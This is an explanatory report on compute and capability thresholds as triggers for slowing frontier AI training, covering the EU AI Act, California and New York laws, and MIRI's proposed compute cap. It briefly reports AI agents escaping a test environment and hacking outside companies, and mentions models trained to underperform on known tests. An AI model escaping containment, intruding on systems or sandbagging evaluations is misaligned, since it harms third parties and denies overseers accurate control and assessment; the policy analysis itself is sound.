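# Compute thresholds and capability thresholds as triggers for limiting the training of new AI models

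## What a rule for limiting new AI models needs from its trigger

A rule that limits the development of AI models needs a trigger, which is a measurable fact that brings the rule into force for a particular model or training run. One possible trigger is a compute threshold, which applies the rule once training a model uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Another is a capability threshold, which applies the rule once a model can do some stated thing, such as carry out a given share of AI research. The rules discussed here would limit how fast developers train successor models, which are new models meant to replace or outperform a developer's current best one, often built with that model's help.

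A developer can estimate a training run's computation before it starts, but the figure only loosely indicates what the finished model can do. Capability is much closer to what people worry about, but nobody can test it until the model exists. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (late 2026), Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a third candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on the company's behalf twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

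### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called its architecture. Training sets the values of the parameters in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and code and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The model's average error on text held out of training is its pretraining loss.

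Post-training turns this predictor into a useful system. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Kaplan says models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants at this stage. Pachocki gives pretraining most of the credit and describes the later methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence it produces.

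The division between pretraining and later training affects how a rule should count computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) found that fine-tuning after pretraining usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pretraining. Yet post-training improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because the rest was so small. That reasoning is now dated, since by January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) listed reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering among the factors that had grown in relative importance.

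### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, nearly always on floating-point numbers (a computer's version of scientific notation), so the unit is called FLOP, for floating-point operation. FLOP is a total, like kilometres travelled, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. It would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed.

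Nobody has to watch the chips to get a decent estimate of the total. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early study by the same Kaplan of what more computation buys, gave a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, chiefly a part that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. That part was minor at the 1,024 tokens Kaplan and colleagues used, but it matters more for models that handle long documents.

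For example, *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model with 69 billion parameters and reports its results after 5 trillion tokens of pretraining. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many parallel blocks and a routing component that sends each token through a few of them, so only 3.8 billion parameters are active for any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the computation in such models depends on the active parameters, while all the parameters take up memory. The estimate is therefore 6 × 3.8 billion × 5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. 600 A100s running at full speed would take roughly a week to do this, and it is about a ninetieth of the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25 operations. Using all 69 billion parameters would make the estimate eighteen times too high.

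Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Multiplying compute by a given factor reduces loss by the same percentage anywhere on the curve. In their fit, ten times the compute cut loss by about 11 percent. Such a regularity is called a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, adds that loss approaches a floor and that the slope of the curve differs between experimental settings. A scaling law is therefore an empirical fit to a particular setting and range of data, and predictions far beyond that range are uncertain.

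The scaling law relates training compute to a model's loss. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Loss can fall smoothly while a model's capabilities jump abruptly, or appear to jump because of how finely testers measure them. The relationship between compute and loss also depends on the architecture and training method, and better methods reach the same loss with fewer operations.

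### Why some people want slower successors

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which developers produce more capable models, without halting development. The case for it starts from the fact that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building their own next versions, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported in September 2026. If each model speeds up work on the next, the time between models shrinks, but the human work of testing a model, understanding its failures and building defences may not get any faster. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried in summer 2026 that new models that significantly raise the stakes of misuse could arrive every couple of weeks, and that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up.

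Carroll was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier, which they said do not exist. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, but they did not call for a slowdown. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

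By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for an actual slowdown, citing the OpenAI incident and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building AI. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two spent now on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. How much the extra time helps would depend on how developers use it. The plan also needs a trigger, because companies cannot keep to a limit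 on the rate of progress without an agreed way to tell when they have reached it.

### The trigger and its consequence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert working group, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that places anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity under more regulatory scrutiny. The form of that scrutiny is a separate choice. A developer that exceeds the value might have to file a report, run tests, wait, or stop.

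The same number can trigger a mild rule or a severe one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in several proposals for international agreements. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training above 10^25 operations. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would only start licensing or monitoring at 10^25, and would forbid training above 10^27. One of Scher's proposals would start oversight at 10^22 and prohibition at 10^24.

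The consequences of a trigger vary as widely among proposals explicitly meant to pace AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another option would make companies spend, say, 70 percent of their compute on serving outside users and 25 percent on safety work done in the open, with the government adjusting the shares as it measures capabilities. Another would cap the risk a company may run, as estimated by third-party assessors. A further option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The trigger for that option is a date, which is very easy to measure.

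How accurate a trigger needs to be depends on what a developer must do once it is met. A crude measure is good enough if the developer only has to file a form, because a false alarm does little harm. If the developer has to cancel a training run, a false alarm does much more harm, and a miss may be worse. Heim and Koessler therefore advise pairing cruder measures with less burdensome and less definitive requirements, and would use compute mainly as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. A pacing rule causes delay, so its false alarms do more harm than those of a reporting rule.

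### Before, during and after a training run

Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, so a regulator has to rely on the planned number of parameters, amount of data and choice of chips, along with any forecast the developer can offer. But the rule can still impose any consequence at this stage, including that the model not be trained at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that developers may already estimate training compute before a run for their own budgets, and that early notice helps them prepare to comply.

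During the training run, the operation count rises and the developer can watch the loss fall. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss that much longer training would reach, so a developer may be able to predict when a run will reach a loss limit. Developers can also save and test copies of the unfinished model, though a copy without post-training may perform well below the eventual product. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would have a role at this stage, since he wants them to help assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models.

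After training, testers can examine the model itself, and a regulator can still delay its release, restrict its use or demand more safeguards. But some requirements no longer make sense. For example, the California working group notes that it is hard to expect a developer to have followed special practices in gathering training data if it learns only after deployment that the rule applied. If the rule is meant to pace AI development, a test required only before public release also comes too late to stop a company from using the finished model internally to help build its successor.

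A rule can apply a capability threshold before a training run starts by measuring the current model and limiting the training of its successor. The rule then depends on a guess about how much more capable the successor will be.

### Five tests for a trigger

Heim and Koessler observe that the easiest measures to take are often not the ones that correlate best with risk. Much of the disagreement over triggers is about how to weigh ease of measurement against correlation with risk. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar tradeoff in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which considers which uses of compute a pacing rule should restrict. They want a definition that slows progress when enforced, that still works when companies try to relabel their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Five questions are enough to assess a trigger.

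1. Does it track danger? A good trigger catches the models that could do serious harm and leaves the rest alone. Even capability is a stand-in here, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute as the trigger for a pause, objects that tests for dangerous capabilities do not address unknown ways of failing.

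2. Does anyone know it in time? The answer depends on the consequence. A ban on training needs a fact that is available before the run or early in it, while a condition on release can wait for the finished model.

3. Can outsiders check it? *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the compute rules it examines rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Access does not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

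4. Can developers game it? Gaming means moving the measurement without changing the danger. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test while it keeps the underlying ability, for instance. Cutting training compute is harder to fake in this way, because with the same methods a smaller run generally produces a weaker model.

5. Does it stay valid as methods improve? A line fixed in operations drifts in two directions at once. The compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so more models cross the line as budgets grow. Meanwhile a model of any given ability takes fewer operations to build, and in time it can slip underneath. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers keep the power to replace the metric altogether, as well as to change the number.

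## What current laws do at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and American laws and bills mostly use 10^26. A developer whose model crosses either threshold mainly has to disclose information and run tests. No EU or US law that uses these numbers prohibits training a model above them, so a pacing rule that did would be a new use of the thresholds. The laws do contain a few powers to keep a finished model off the market, and an early draft of a California bill would have stopped some training runs from starting.

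### The EU's number and the test behind it

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, began to apply a year later. The strictest of these rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

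The legal test is therefore about capability, and compute is a proxy for it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares a model with the frontier, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that it does not refer to a fixed level of capability. The leading models would stay in the class even if every developer stopped improving them. A pacing rule meant to hold development at a particular level of capability would need a different test.

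Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to measure high-impact capabilities and leaves the Commission to specify them. Until it does, the guidelines say, a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) has to notify the Commission only if the model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large modification of a model already in the class. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. It also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market, which helps explain why the drafters wanted a number that is available earlier.

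The provider can contest the presumption under Article 52 by arguing in its notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and can submit forecast benchmark results as well as achieved ones, so it can make its case before the model exists. It cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to manage. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, but the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

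Rebuttal covers models that the threshold catches wrongly. The European Commission can also designate models that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used and the kinds of input and output. The Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. This is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, since the threshold determines only which models the Commission examines first.

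Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Commission's aim of singling out the most advanced models could justify either. The July 2026 text of the Act still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and it marks no changes to Articles 51, 52 or 93 from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

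### How the EU counts operations

The Act's threshold is based on cumulative compute. As a general rule, the Commission says a provider should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That covers pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of existing ones, it has to count the compute used to train those models too.

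Providers may leave some computation out of the total, including evaluations and safety testing, which do not make the model more capable, and experiments that help only by teaching researchers something. They may also leave out the training of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and of a parent model used in distillation, where a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. The last exclusion matters for successor models because a developer can use a lot of computation to train a parent and count only the smaller amount used to train the new model.

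A provider can estimate the total from the model's architecture, as in the rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, or from the hardware. The hardware formula in the guidelines is:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent of that peak on average, together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in more than nine months. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, although chips can perform many more low-precision operations in the same time.

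The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25 without misreporting anything. If the same number determined whether a company could train its next model, companies would have good reason to plan runs within the margin of error, and regulators would need a rule for such cases.

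Providers should make their first estimate before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they arrived at it. If it is below, they have to keep tracking their compute use in case later training pushes the model over the threshold. So the EU already asks for the main information regulators would need to apply a compute limit on training, at about the time they would need it.

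A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission expects that few modifications are currently that large. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model on this scale takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

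The Commission treats everything the original provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. That makes sense for duties that last throughout a model's life. But under this reading, a company could use new reinforcement learning to turn an old pretrained model into a much more capable product without making a successor. A rule that limits successors would need its own definition of a new model.

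### What the EU can require, and what it can withdraw

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider has to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack. Under the guidelines, the model's life begins when the large pretraining run starts, and the risk assessment continues from then on.

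Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. The code's safety chapter comes closer to limiting training than anything in the Act itself. Its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the commitment sets no shared level of compute or capability at which work has to stop.

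Article 93 contains the main power to restrict a model. It allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, or that the provider reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these rules, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions.

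Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's place on the market. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, and crossing 10^25 operations does not by itself trigger any of these measures. Under the guidelines, a model used in a company's internal processes counts as on the market if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company that kept a model in-house to help build the next one could therefore argue that the Act did not yet apply to it. People who want to pace development are most concerned about this use.

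### The American number and California's vetoed bill

The American threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including planned training, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The Commerce Department could revise both thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, 2026).

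California's legislature took up the same number in SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March 2024 draft. Under that draft, before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, such as enabling an attack that caused mass casualties. It would have had to certify that judgement under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule this out would have needed safeguards in place, including a means of shutting the model down. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm still remained, it would not have been allowed to start training.

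This was a limit on training triggered by a number of operations, but the number only determined which developers had to judge whether to go ahead. They would have based that decision on their own forecasts of what the model would be able to do.

The March draft also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. The words "in 2024" remained in the definition, apparently by mistake, and the committee noted that the bill's author had agreed to remove them. But the version the Senate passed in May still set the comparison as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If better methods let developers match such a model with a tenth of the operations by 2027, the May version would have covered a 2027 model trained with 10^25 operations. Without the date, the comparison would have been with a model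 trained with 10^26 operations using the methods of the time, so the performance needed for coverage would have risen as methods improved.

Legislators then replaced the performance test with one based on cost. By July, a covered model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing (Orrick, 2024). At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. Below that price, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still cost too little for the bill to apply. The change protected smaller companies, but falling prices would have gradually taken models out of the bill's reach, whereas the May version would have kept up with better methods.

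The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), no longer told developers not to start training, but it still imposed duties before training began. A developer needed protection against theft and misuse, a way to shut down the model and its training promptly, and a written safety protocol. The protocol had to explain the conditions for a shutdown and how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct, or comparably severe harm.

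After training a model, a developer would have been barred by the bill from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from using it for anything except training, evaluation, or complying with the law. On a plain reading, that would have prevented a company from using a dangerous model to help develop its successor, even in private. Neither the EU Act nor the later state laws have such a direct rule on internal use.

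Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds for both training and fine-tuning by regulation and reviewed them every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

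Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to the choice of models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first argument applies to any compute threshold, whatever duties it triggers. Yet a year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold and much lighter duties, which suggests that his objection to the threshold depended partly on the duties attached to it.

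### The state laws that passed

That law was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. It followed the report of the expert working group that Newsom convened after the veto. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run for which it intends to use that much compute. Kaplan has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that many important models may fall outside the definition.

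SB 53 adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Outsiders can easily check revenue in a company's accounts, but revenue measures the company's ability to handle the paperwork, and a well-funded new company could train a very capable model while earning little.

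The state cannot use SB 53 to block a model, but it can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework. A company that promised in its framework to stop training under certain conditions would therefore face a penalty for continuing, though the law does not require companies to make such a promise.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple it is to tell, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations all favour compute over tests of a finished model. Changing the compute threshold would still require a new law, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change it by regulation.

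New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, along with some cheaper models distilled from them. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act drops the prohibition on deployment, keeps the 10^26 threshold, uses the same $500 million revenue test as California's law, and requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

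Both states kept the compute threshold but dropped the power to stop a model, probably in part because AI companies had lobbied against both original bills.

### Federal bills and the White House Accord

No federal law has replaced the reporting duty in Biden's order. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled (O'Brien, 2026).

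Some members of Congress have wanted to go further. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have made federal evaluation a condition of deploying any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (a duty of care). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. It could therefore displace California's and New York's thresholds while creating a stronger power than either state has.

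Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. A Republican objection blocked Warner's attempt to advance his own AI safety bill, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

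On the day that Everett and Gold's report appeared, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the name does not indicate a capability threshold. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

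The monitoring is supposed to cover training as well as deployment, so it would begin earlier than many of the duties in the state laws. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

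## The case for training compute as the trigger

Defenders of training compute as a trigger want to use it in two ways. Most academic defenders want a filter, which uses the number of operations to pick out models that regulators should examine. Some researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI favour a hard cap, which forbids training any model with more than a certain number of operations. The critics were mostly writing about the filters in EU and US law, and several of their objections are much more serious for a cap.

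### What makes compute attractive

The fullest defences of the filter are a paper by Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. Heim co-wrote both, and they list nearly the same properties of training compute.

Both papers start from the observation that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss, that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so even an accidental failure affects more people. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a small specialised model, such as one for designing biological molecules, could be dangerous after very little training.

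Compute is also a single number that means the same thing on any hardware. Data quality has many dimensions, and capability benchmarks go out of date. Pistillo and colleagues noted that the industry had no standard way to measure and report compute, although the European Commission's guidelines have since provided one for the EU.

Outsiders can check compute without learning a developer's secrets, at least in principle. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses their chips, because that is how they bill. They can use those records to make a hardware-based estimate of the operations in a training run without seeing the model's architecture or data. An outside test of capability requires access to the model itself, which developers have been reluctant to give. Current rules mostly don't use this advantage yet, since they rely on developers' own figures. Pistillo and colleagues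 say that a threshold will be ineffective if regulators cannot tell whether a developer has reached it.

Finally, a high compute threshold spares universities and small companies, because they can't afford training runs that large. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. This protection weakens over time, because the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports using compute as a filter but projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator with a fixed threshold would have to examine more models each year, including many that were no longer near the frontier.

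### Knowing before the run starts

Compute suits a rule that has to stop a training run mainly because developers know it in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that companies have a strong incentive to estimate it accurately, since a frontier run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. By contrast, Pistillo and colleagues say that testers can reliably determine a model's capabilities only after training. A developer may therefore not know whether a capability threshold covers its next model until it has paid to train it.

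That is too late for a rule meant to keep the model from being built, because the developer could already be using it internally and someone might steal it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take this argument furthest. They say that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which would require much more invasive monitoring. The same applies to a model that can do a large share of AI research, because it could find more efficient training methods that make up for a shortage of chips.

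Compute also gives developers a definite stopping point, so they can plan a smaller run that stays within the limit. That is the intended result of a cap, though under a filter it might look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

However, knowing the number of operations in advance only establishes whether the rule applies, not how dangerous the model will be. That is enough to make a rule workable, but whether the rule is good depends on where the threshold is set.

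### Compute as a filter

Pistillo and colleagues describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls it a simple but imprecise way to select models for capability tests, reporting and incident monitoring. Other areas of law also use numerical thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

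Heim and Koessler would base the safeguards a developer needs on this closer look, especially on capability tests. But they would allow regulators to require a few precautions, such as strong security during training, on the basis of compute alone. The developer could drop these precautions if tests later showed that the model was harmless.

This approach is hard to extend to a pacing rule, because a company cannot test a model that the rule stopped it from training. If the filter wrongly selects a harmless model, tests will reveal the mistake and the company can relax its security, but nobody may ever find out that a cap has blocked a harmless model.

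Where a regulator should set a compute threshold depends on which mistakes it is more willing to make. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and considered thresholds above, at and below it. A threshold above the frontier covers only the few models most likely to have unprecedented abilities, but it could miss a dangerous one. A threshold below the frontier leaves a margin of safety but also covers many harmless models. Heim and Koessler advise that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds so that they apply to fewer developers.

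### Compute as a hard cap

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, attach the strictest possible requirement to a low threshold. They drafted an international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence. They define this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide cap, and drafted a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

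The MIRI researchers say they would prefer to limit training according to the capabilities of the resulting model. They use compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Their draft has the following limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
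| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |

The main ceiling of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the usual American one. It is also slightly below the compute used to train some of the strongest openly available models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at about 3 × 10^24. They chose the ceiling because they do not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some room for better methods.

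The lower ceiling for further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published the parameters of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using published models, but they may be able to prevent large improvements to them.

The lower threshold, 10^22 operations, is more than hobbyists are likely to use by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. The range from 10^22 to 10^24 is partly for gathering information. Inspectors would see the training code and data, and the agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model. That body could also pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities, so the draft uses capability as a trigger, but only for runs below the compute ceiling.

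Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They prefer to guess low because a ceiling that is too low deprives people of useful models, while one that is too high could, in their view, lead to human extinction. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Heim and Koessler, who advise pairing strict requirements with high thresholds, give much more weight to the burden on developers. Better measurements of compute would not settle this disagreement, because it is mainly about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will find a ceiling of 10^24 far too low.

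### What the cap needs besides a number

The draft agreement relies on controlling chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic. So someone with a small hidden cluster could reach the monitored band fairly easily, but exceeding the main ceiling would be impractical.

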